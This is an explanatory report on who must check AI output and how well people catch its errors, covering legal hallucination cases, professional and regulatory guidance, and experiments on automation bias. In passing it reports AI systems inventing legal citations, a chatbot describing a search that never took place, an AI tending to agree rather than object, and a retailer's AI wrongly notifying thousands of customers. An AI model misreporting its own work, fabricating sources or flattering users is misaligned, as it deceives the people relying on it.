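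*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, is the most widely used list of such decisions. It mainly includes cases in which a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on fabricated material. The list had 1,455 cases in May 2026. The legal software company Vaquill AI found 2,184 in the 10 October version, about 50% more than in May, and 1,492 of them were from the United States.

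Some of the increase probably comes from more people using AI and more people reporting cases to Charlotin. The list doesn't include the total number of AI-assisted filings, so readers can't use it to work out what share contain errors. It also over-represents the mistakes that are easiest to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but a brief that leaves out a helpful case, or argues a weak point because an assistant suggested it, usually loses without the mistake reaching the list.

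Many of the people who file such material aren't lawyers, and the SRA can't discipline someone who has no licence. Lee counted at least 38 decisions in the United Kingdom. Of those he could trace, 21 involved people representing themselves and 10 involved lawyers.

### Audit, medicine and government

International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220, which the Financial Reporting Council revised in 2021, makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for its quality. The partner must review the significant matters and judgements, and the standard names automation bias as something that can distort an auditor's judgement. The partner must also determine that the team has the competence and "sufficient time" for the work. If the team lacks either, the partner must act, for example by asking the firm for more or different people.

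The standard covers the whole audit, whether or not the team uses AI, so it offers little help with checking a particular AI summary. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI, and found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. An audit partner may therefore have the time the standard requires but not know where the tool tends to fail.

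The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), which oversees doctors and other health workers, published *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* in 2024. Practitioners remain responsible for safe care and must apply human judgement to anything an AI tool produces. A doctor who uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, must check that the notes are accurate and relevant. Ahpra also expects practitioners to understand a tool well enough to use it safely, which includes knowing its limits and when they shouldn't use it.

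An AI scribe's notes are easier to check than most AI output because the doctor was in the room. If she reads them soon after the visit, she knows whether the patient mentioned chest pain, but by the tenth patient of the morning she may not remember who did.

The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025), for civil servants, asks for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and says people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. When a service such as a public chatbot has to answer too fast for anyone to review each reply, officials should instead test the system fully before release and check it regularly afterwards. New Zealand's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service: GenAI* (2025) lets review vary with the risk, so an internal summary may need less checking than a letter about someone's benefits.

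Both governments accept that people will not read everything AI produces. But someone must first judge how closely each document needs checking, and a document's purpose is a poor guide to what is wrong with it. An official might only skim an internal summary because it seems low-risk, and a minister might rely on it a month later.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, and it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to overrule the system, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must fit the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent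 people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is closer to the auditing standard than to most of the legal profession's guidance, because the organisation has to equip the reviewer.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

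Most office use of an assistant falls outside Article 14 because systems are classified as high-risk by their intended purpose, and the list of high-risk purposes does not include drafting a market report, summarising a meeting or writing a contract. If the consultant's firm used the same assistant to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk, and the firm could take on the duties of a developer. An AI system meant to help judges research and interpret the law is also generally high-risk, but one that helps a solicitor write to the judge is not.

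### Who must check what

| Document | Who checks | What | How thoroughly | If time or expertise is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | Solicitors, with supervisors and firms accountable | All work, especially cases named in court | Enough to be sure that each case is genuine, relevant and helps the argument | Supervisors must make sure staff are competent; nothing on time |
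| Law Society | Solicitors | Everything they submit to a court | Every citation, in the final version | Firms should train staff; nothing on time |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Lawyers | Output they rely on or submit | Depends on the tool and task; a prior test may be enough | Lawyers may draw on others' knowledge of the tool |
| Alabama State Bar | A lawyer, then a second reviewer for briefs | Citations, statutes and facts | Every one, against authoritative sources | A lawyer reviews the work of untrained staff; review time is billable |
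| Auditing standard 220 | Audit partner and team | Significant matters and judgements | As professional judgement requires | Partner must act to get more or different resources |
| Ahpra | The practitioner | Output used in care, including notes | For accuracy and relevance | Practitioner must understand the tool well enough to use it safely |
| *AI Playbook* | Civil servants | High-risk decisions above all | At the "right stages" | Test before release and monitor afterwards |
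| New Zealand's guidance | Public servants | Generative AI output | In proportion to risk | Lighter review where risk is low |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the organisation assigns | High-risk systems | In proportion to risk, autonomy and setting | Organisation must provide competence, training, authority and support |

The lawyers' documents are the most exact about what to check but offer the least help to someone who can't check it. Presumably a lawyer without the time should ask for an extension or refuse the work. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on the ABA's AI task force, told AFP much the same in an article carried by The Straits Times: "Just do your job and read the cases." He is surely right about citations, but it is less clear what a junior lawyer should do about an argument she isn't experienced enough to judge when her firm expects her to use AI and meet a tight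 deadline.

Regulators may be starting to put more of the burden of verification on firms. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, issued its first formal AI guidance in May 2026. The title of Rich (2026), *Bar AI Guidance Shifts Verification Duty Focus To Law Firms*, describes the guidance as a move in that direction. The SRA already requires firms to have effective systems for supervision.

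### The criticism: a duty that people can't perform

The best-known case against such duties is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input.

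Green argued, from research on how people work with algorithms, that people are mostly unable to perform the role these policies give them. They often can't tell when the algorithm is wrong, and their overrides may make decisions worse. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm. Because a human is formally in charge, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and present it as safe. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who used the algorithm instead of the people who chose it.

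The first of these claims only partly applies to AI assistants. Green had in mind tools such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't verify by looking something up. The lawyers in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* could easily have looked up their citations, but didn't. Green's argument is much stronger for the faulty inference or the missing consideration in the heat-pump report, which no lookup would reveal. Experiments are needed to show how often reviewers do find errors.

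His point about legitimacy applies more widely. A firm can buy an assistant that it knows will make mistakes, require a partner to sign everything, and tell its regulator that it has oversight. The Alabama State Bar expects lawyers to review a tool's accuracy before they adopt it, but none of the lawyers' bodies in the table asks a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers find. Green wanted something close to this for government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject its case.

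In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They received much of the blame, although the panel's design had misled them.

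The barrister in *Ayinde* is a poor example of this because she could have looked up five cases in an afternoon, and her account of what happened did not convince the court. A better example is a junior employee whose manager tells her to use the assistant, counts on the hours it saves and has her sign the result. She has no say in which tool the firm buys or how long she gets to check its output. The High Court asked who had trained and supervised the barrister, which suggests that judges can see this problem, even though most of the court's sanctions still fell on individuals.

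### The reply: liability makes people careful and compensates victims

Defenders of these duties can answer that somebody has to be responsible, and that people check more carefully when they are. The second claim has some support from an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which volunteers did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from relying on the aid. This fits the case for liability well if employers hold people to account for accuracy, but less well if, for example, a law firm judges its lawyers mainly on turnaround time.

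An earlier experiment with professionals was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no measurable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked more and made fewer errors. The experiment had only about 25 pilots, so it could have missed a modest effect. But lawyers resemble pilots more than they resemble student volunteers, since they are already liable for their mistakes, and one more warning may add little.

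Judges have been fining lawyers for invented citations since 2023, yet new cases continue to appear, so the threat of punishment is not enough by itself to prevent them. It is unclear how much the fines deter lawyers. Lawyers' use of AI has grown so much that there might have been far more cases without them. A $1,000 fine and a three-hour course seem unlikely to deter a busy firm, although a referral to the regulator might.

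The claim about victims has firmer support. An AI system has no money or legal personality, so a client who receives bad advice needs a person or company to sue. In *Ayinde*, the council recovered part of its costs because the court could order the barrister and the law centre to pay. If responsibility lay with "the AI", the council would have had to pursue a software company it had no contract with. The Law Society's chief executive, quoted in Today's Conveyancer, holds both solicitors and developers responsible for harm but wants it to be easier to prove what caused it and who should pay.

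Still, holding a lawyer responsible doesn't always compensate the person harmed. In *Ibach v Stewart*, the Alabama court dismissed the appeal, so the lawyer's client lost too. The client could perhaps sue the lawyer for negligence, but would have to show that the appeal might have succeeded if the brief had cited real cases.

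## Should the AI be treated as a tool or as a colleague?

Courts and regulators hold people responsible for the AI output they use, but some companies have started giving AI agents names, job titles and managers. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human-resources and finance managers. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. One logistics executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets as "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

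People who argue over whether to treat the AI as a tool or a colleague may be arguing about how to write its instructions, which work to give it, or who is responsible for its mistakes, and the answer can be different for each.

### Instructions, division of work and responsibility

Mollick's advice to treat AI like a person is mostly about how to give it instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he said in a webinar that treating AI this way gets people "90% of the way there". The blog post *AI & Relationships* quotes his reason from *Co-Intelligence*: AI behaves like a human in many ways.

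He also calls the comparison a trap because users still have to remember that they are dealing with "a software process". The 90% is a figure of speech and has nothing to do with checking. A consultant who has talked to the assistant like a colleague all morning may come to expect it to be as embarrassed about a false number as a colleague would be.

People can also talk to an AI like a colleague but use it only as a tool. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* describes a ten-month trial in which 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. They mostly asked for help with routine tasks such as interpreting technical data or editing text. They asked for a recommendation in only 4% of the questions, so they seem to have made the decisions themselves.

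Treating the AI as a tool or as a colleague doesn't change who is responsible for the work. Suppose the consultant writes the assistant a friendly, detailed brief and lets it draft the whole heat-pump report. She has treated it as a colleague in how she wrote to it and how much work she gave it, but her client's contract is still with her firm, not the assistant. She can consistently accept the colleague comparison for writing prompts and reject it for responsibility. It is less clear whether people keep the two separate in practice.

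### Instrument, junior or teammate

People who call AI a tool mostly want to keep control of the decision. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers who found a use of AI acceptable usually described the system as a tool. They treated its output as provisional, limited what it could do and made clear who was responsible for the final decision. One software engineer was comfortable as long as the system only made suggestions, because an accountable person has to be able to "stand behind the decision". The interviews can't show whether thinking of AI as a tool leads people to review its output, or whether people who already plan to review everything find "tool" the natural word.

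Guidance for lawyers favors treating AI as a junior colleague. According to the National Law Review, the Alabama State Bar treats AI much like a non-lawyer assistant, and the supervising lawyer remains fully responsible for the work. Jared Spataro of Microsoft, which sells AI agents, applies the same idea to business. He predicts the rise of the "agent boss", a worker who builds, delegates to and manages AI agents.

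A teammate is supposed to do more than carry out instructions, for example by contributing ideas or finding weaknesses in other people's. Treating an AI as a teammate doesn't have to mean treating it as an equal. Willison (2026) quotes Jon Udell, who dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because he thinks it cedes authority to machines. Udell sees the loop as belonging to people, who recruit agents to join their team.

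### How an AI differs from a junior

A junior colleague is probably the most useful comparison for someone who has to check AI output, since many professionals already know how to supervise junior staff. But much of what makes that supervision effective is missing with an AI.

After a few months, a supervisor may know that a junior is careless with units but careful with dates, and she can check his work accordingly. It is harder to learn where an AI tool will make mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an account of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, describes modern AI tools as failing rarely but unpredictably. Some patterns do exist, and anyone who has read about *Ayinde* knows to look up the citations. But a new model can change the pattern overnight, whereas a supervisor usually keeps working with the same junior.

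The supervisor can also ask a junior analyst what he did. If the market size looks wrong, the analyst can say which table he used and admit that he wasn't sure about the row. A chatbot will answer the same question fluently, but it generates that answer the same way it generated the report, so it may describe a search that never took place. An agent's work can be easier to trace than a person's, because its software can log every file it opens and every row it drops. Such a log is a more reliable record of what was done than an analyst's memory, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent used one table and not another.

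A junior employee who invents a source can lose his job, and he knows this while he is writing. An AI can't bear any consequences, so people have to bear all of them. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would give an AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus. The manager was right about that, but wrong to conclude that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

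Juniors also improve, which is much of the reason for correcting them. If the consultant tells an assistant that a table counts units sold, not units installed, she fixes the current report, but the next one may contain the same mistake unless the product stores her correction or she adds it to her standing instructions. Larger improvements come when the developer releases a new model, and her supervision does little to speed that up. Managers still seem quite willing to give feedback. In the experiment that Wiles and colleagues ran after their survey, about 85% of managers who believed a tool had drafted their documents would have given feedback to improve it, compared with about 93% for a human employee.

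The bar's analogy between AI and a paralegal works well as a rule about responsibility, which is its purpose: a lawyer can't blame either one for mistakes in her work. It is a worse guide to how closely she should check. Because of the jagged frontier, an AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems no harder, so ten good reports from an AI are weaker evidence about the eleventh than ten from a junior.

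### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best-known evidence for calling AI a teammate comes from an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Mollick and colleagues (2025), first reported the experiment. The journal version covers 791 professionals.

The participants joined one-day online workshops between May and July 2024 and developed product ideas for real needs in their own business units, such as oral care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July, and people who received it had an hour of training first. Expert judges, who didn't know how each proposal had been produced, scored its quality from 1 to 10.

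| Quality compared with a person alone without AI | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Baseline | +0.37 standard deviations (about 9.6%) |
| A pair | +0.24 (about 6.3%) | +0.39 (about 10.2%) |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the average by about 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from individuals without AI.

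This is good evidence that a 2024 model improved early product ideas, and current models are much more capable. It is weaker evidence that people should think of AI as a teammate. The researchers never told some participants to treat the AI as a tool and others to treat it as a colleague, so "teammate" is their interpretation of the results. A very good tool could have produced the same results. The prompting advice doesn't seem to have mattered much, since only 38% of participants with AI used the suggested prompts and the others did equally well.

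The experiment didn't test how well people check the AI's output. Nobody planted errors, and the judges rated quality, novelty and feasibility, so a proposal with an invented sales figure could still have scored well.

Some of the results are still relevant to checking AI output. Participants came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that AI tends to agree where a human teammate would object, and that people may be worse at judging ideas they developed with AI because they haven't absorbed them as deeply. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because their five ideas were better on average.

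In many of the proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. Individuals with AI wrote nearly 900 words on average, compared with about 380 without it, so a checker has more than twice as much to read. People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, so the fluent text doesn't seem to have made them overconfident.

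Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and one author had been a paid consultant to the company. The researchers disclosed both and say they kept full independence.

### The same documents under different names

To test whether a label such as "tool" or "colleague" affects how well people check AI output, researchers need to give people identical work under different labels and count the errors they catch. Very few have done this. The main experiment, by Wiles and colleagues, is reported in a preliminary draft from March 2026. Three of its four authors work for the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm.

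The registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, dates the trial to January 2026. The final sample had 813 managers from the survey, who each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human-resources managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets. The researchers told one group that the documents were drafted with an AI tool. Another group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

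Across the whole sample, the label did not significantly affect any main outcome. Managers who believed a tool had drafted the documents caught about 41% of the errors, and the other groups caught almost exactly the same share.

The results were different for managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Managers in organisations with AI on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
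|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer, when asking could cost them money | 50% | About 72% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | About 27% |

Wiles and colleagues think the label only matters where people find it credible. A manager who has never met an "AI employee" may read the phrase as marketing and check as usual. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small group. If 23% of the final sample worked for organisations with AI on the organisation chart, there were only about 60 of these managers per label. The accountability results are also statistically weaker than the others. The researchers randomised the label but could not randomise where managers worked, and organisations with AI on the chart tended to be larger and keener on AI. They tested whether company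 size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, and found that none did.

The descriptions also differed in more than the name. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves, while the others read that somebody or something else had written the drafts. Wiles's explanation, in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, is that she would read through a ChatGPT email before sending it because her name is at the bottom. If so, how carefully people check a draft may depend on whether they feel it is theirs. A company that calls its AI a tool could then still lose that care if one department runs the tool and another approves its output.

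The extra requests for review were often sensible, even though they look like passing the problem on. The researchers paid managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking when they had caught most. In organisations that list AI on the organisation chart, managers who read "AI employee" made the right choice about asking more often, probably because most of them had missed many errors. Whether a firm gains from this depends on how well the next reviewer checks the work.

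Coverage of the experiment has left out most of these limits. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) opens with the finding that people caught 18% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the same figure for a study of more than 1,200 managers. Readers could easily take this for an average effect, which the March draft did not find.

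*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) seems to point the opposite way on responsibility. It found that people held a human who worked with AI more responsible for the outcome, even when this was unwarranted. The two findings may be compatible, because Wiles and colleagues asked managers about documents they had just reviewed themselves, while the AIHR paper concerns how people assign blame in teams. If both are right, an employee might feel less responsible for an AI's mistake while others blame her more.

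### Objections to "colleague" and to "tool"

People usually object to human-like names because they suggest abilities the software lacks. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* warns that calling an agent a colleague can imply that it has its own judgement and responsibility. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives an example from interviews by Wiles and colleagues, in which an organisation had named its agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake, instead of asking who had let it do that job or who had read its work.

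Human names can also mislead people who never chose to work with the agent. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* describes a hypothetical employee who emails an agent about medical leave and gets a reply from a company address with a corporate signature. She can't tell that an AI wrote it, and the article leaves open whether the reply could bind the company.

Defenders of the teammate comparison can reply that it makes some people check more. One team of engineering students in *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) gave the same design prompt to four AI models and looked through the answers together for problems, an exercise they called a "hallucination fire-drill". This is a good habit, although nobody measured how many errors it caught, and a user who thought of all four models as tools could do the same. The problem of the misleading email is simple to fix by saying in the signature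 that the sender is an AI.

Calling AI a tool can also mislead people, because most tools don't act on their own. ITPro notes that the word can hide an agent's ability to act across several systems. A manager who approves "a new email tool" may not realise that it can send messages as well as draft them. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large American retailer whose AI was working from faulty instructions. In less than six hours, it wrongly notified over 18,000 customers of refunds and cancellations. But people already use many dangerous machines without calling them colleagues. They limit what the machines can do and make sure someone can switch them off. Under the same approach, the retailer's AI could have drafted the messages but not sent them.

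Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may well give it curt instructions and get poor work back, which is another objection implied by Mollick's case for treating AI like a person. But they can write better instructions without changing their mind about what the software is.

### Whose mistake is it?

People who agree that the AI can't be responsible still disagree about who is. Entrepreneur reports on a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders about who should answer for a serious AI error. Roughly a quarter chose the person using the AI, another quarter chose that person's manager, and another quarter chose the firm's risk team. About one in ten held the vendor responsible, and a similar number didn't know.

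The National Law Review's article puts responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent for the task, even if the agent ranks above her on the organisational chart. This rule is clear and gives her a reason to check the agent's work. It also suits the employer, who may have chosen the agent. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware told ITPro that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Wilczek thinks an executive who approves an agent's role should answer for the design of that role, while an employee who reviews one case should answer only for the decision she can actually make.

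Wilczek's rule is fairer, but in a large company it could let everyone blame someone else's part of the process. To prevent this, ITPro recommends giving every important AI workflow a named human owner with the authority to change or suspend it. For the heat-pump report, the owner could be the consultant if she chose the agent and can refuse to send its output. If the partners chose the agent and promised the client a report by Friday, one of them should be the owner.

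## How often do people catch the errors?

In a test by Wiles and colleagues, managers caught about 41% of the planted errors. Many experiments don't measure this detection rate, but how often people reach the right answer when the AI is right, when it is wrong, or when they have no AI. The two measures can differ a lot. For example, a doctor who never opens the assistant may reach the right diagnosis without having caught any error in its advice.

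### The consultants' experiment

The jagged frontier got its name from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, covers 758 consultants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. The consultants had good reason to try hard, since their results could affect their bonuses.

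About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Their answers averaged 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. The weaker consultants gained the most.

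The other 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands could grow most. They had a spreadsheet of figures, along with notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The right answer came from 84.5% of the consultants working without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training.

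Surprisingly, the trained group did worst. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it doesn't suggest that a short course in prompting protects people from the AI's errors. The trained group also spent the least time on the problem, averaging about 26 minutes, compared with 38 for consultants without AI.

Other graders, who didn't know the right answer, scored how clear and persuasive the recommendations were. They gave higher scores to those written with AI, even when these were wrong. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 out of 10 when consultants wrote them alone, and using AI added an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong recommendations written with AI therefore scored roughly a point higher than right ones written without it, which averaged 6.0. A partner who reads a report for plausibility before releasing it does much the same job as these graders.

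The researchers used only one problem of this kind, and they chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. Mollick, who worked on the experiment, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that such a task was hard to find. The team used the AI's blind spots to make sure its answer would be "wrong, but convincing". The average fall of 19 percentage points therefore measures what consultants lose by relying on the AI when it fails, not how often it fails in their normal work. A 2026 model might well read the interviews correctly, and consultants would then probably do better with it than without it until they reached a problem it gets wrong.

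### Doctors given wrong advice

Several newer experiments come from medicine. One is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. They gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors could consult GPT-4o's advice on each case alongside their usual references. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

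Assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and those given error-free advice averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for doctors given flawed advice and 90.5% for those given error-free advice.

Only half of the first group's cases contained an error. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they got about 62% of the flawed ones right. That figure isn't a detection rate, because some of the right answers probably came from doctors who never saw the bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

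The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. The gap between its two groups combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. Other research suggests that wrong advice can itself do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

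Experience helps people catch errors, but experienced people still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

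The experiment didn't use a language model, and the product was fictitious. The radiologists saw a rating without persuasive prose, so the experiment can't show whether fluent text makes the problem worse. But these were specialists doing the central task of their job, and even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The consultant's knowledge of heat pumps should make her more likely to notice a bad forecast, but she could still miss it.

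Doctors in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tried to diagnose rare blood diseases before seeing a model's answer, so they could compare it with their own. They then tried again, and later saw the model's reasoning too. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise (one odds ratio has a confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900), so only the direction of the effect is informative.

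A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors each assessed six cases, three of them with advice that contained deliberate errors. Doctors who also saw warning cues about the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. Because both groups received the errors, the trial can't show how much the errors affected scores.

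The newer model may matter less in such a trial than one would expect. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the researchers decide in advance how many mistakes participants will see. The trial can therefore show how people respond to an error in the new model's advice, but not how many errors a doctor would normally see.

### Doctors editing the AI's drafts

In the diagnosis trials, doctors could ignore the AI. A doctor who has to edit an AI's draft starts from its text, which is closer to what the consultant did with her 20 pages. In a simulated exercise, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

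Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts with errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI-generated drafts, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

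The doctors had the knowledge they needed to catch the errors. A primary-care doctor knows the signs of a blood clot, and would presumably have thought of one if the patient had described them in her office. Most of the doctors overlooked a missing warning, and most also overlooked a misspelled medicine, although the misspelling was visible on the page and seems much easier to check. Four errors are too few to compare types of error properly, but the result gives reason to doubt that people reliably catch even simple ones.

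The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, some of whom might also have missed the ketoacidosis. Because it was a simulation, the doctors may have been less careful than usual, since no real patient could come to harm, or more careful, since they knew that researchers would look at their edits.

Experiments with planted errors usually include more errors than people would normally see, because researchers need enough of them to measure how often people catch them. In this experiment, 22% of the drafts were faulty. In a separate study of AI-drafted replies to patients, described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 7% of the drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, about 47 of every 1,000 messages sent would be unsafe.

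This estimate is rough because the two studies defined errors differently and newer models may write fewer unsafe drafts. It also assumes that doctors catch rare errors as often as common ones, which may well be too optimistic.

The doctors' detection rate of about a third is not far from the managers' 41%, even though the work was very different. Both figures describe what one person finds in one pass through a document. Neither includes false alarms, such as a correct sentence that a doctor "fixed". False alarms matter because a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect detection rate but save no time.

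### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a preprint by Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments on what people do when a chatbot is wrong about half of the time. More than 1,300 people took part, in nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask GPT-4o for help as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

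The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants. Those without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with AI answered 71.0% correctly when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with AI were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

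Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for this behaviour, in which a person accepts the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as a driver does when using satellite navigation. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought that can replace both quick intuition and slow deliberation.

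People who followed the chatbot's wrong answers had not necessarily stopped thinking. More than half of the answers given without AI were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of first. Some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have checked it and found that it agreed with their own intuition. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with bad advice is therefore a better measure of the harm than the share who followed the bad advice (79.8%).

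An assistant that was wrong half of the time still raised the average score, from 45.8% to about 51%. If people had behaved the same way regardless of the assistant's accuracy, any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have helped on average. This partly explains why people are content to use AI without much checking. However, the consultant's client will care more about the one wrong market size than about the consultant's average.

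In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. When the chatbot was wrong, regular users (those who consulted it at least twice) answered 20.4% of the questions correctly without a time limit and 12.1% with one. The time limit mostly lowered scores in general, including those of people who hardly used the chatbot, and did not make people noticeably worse at telling good advice from bad.

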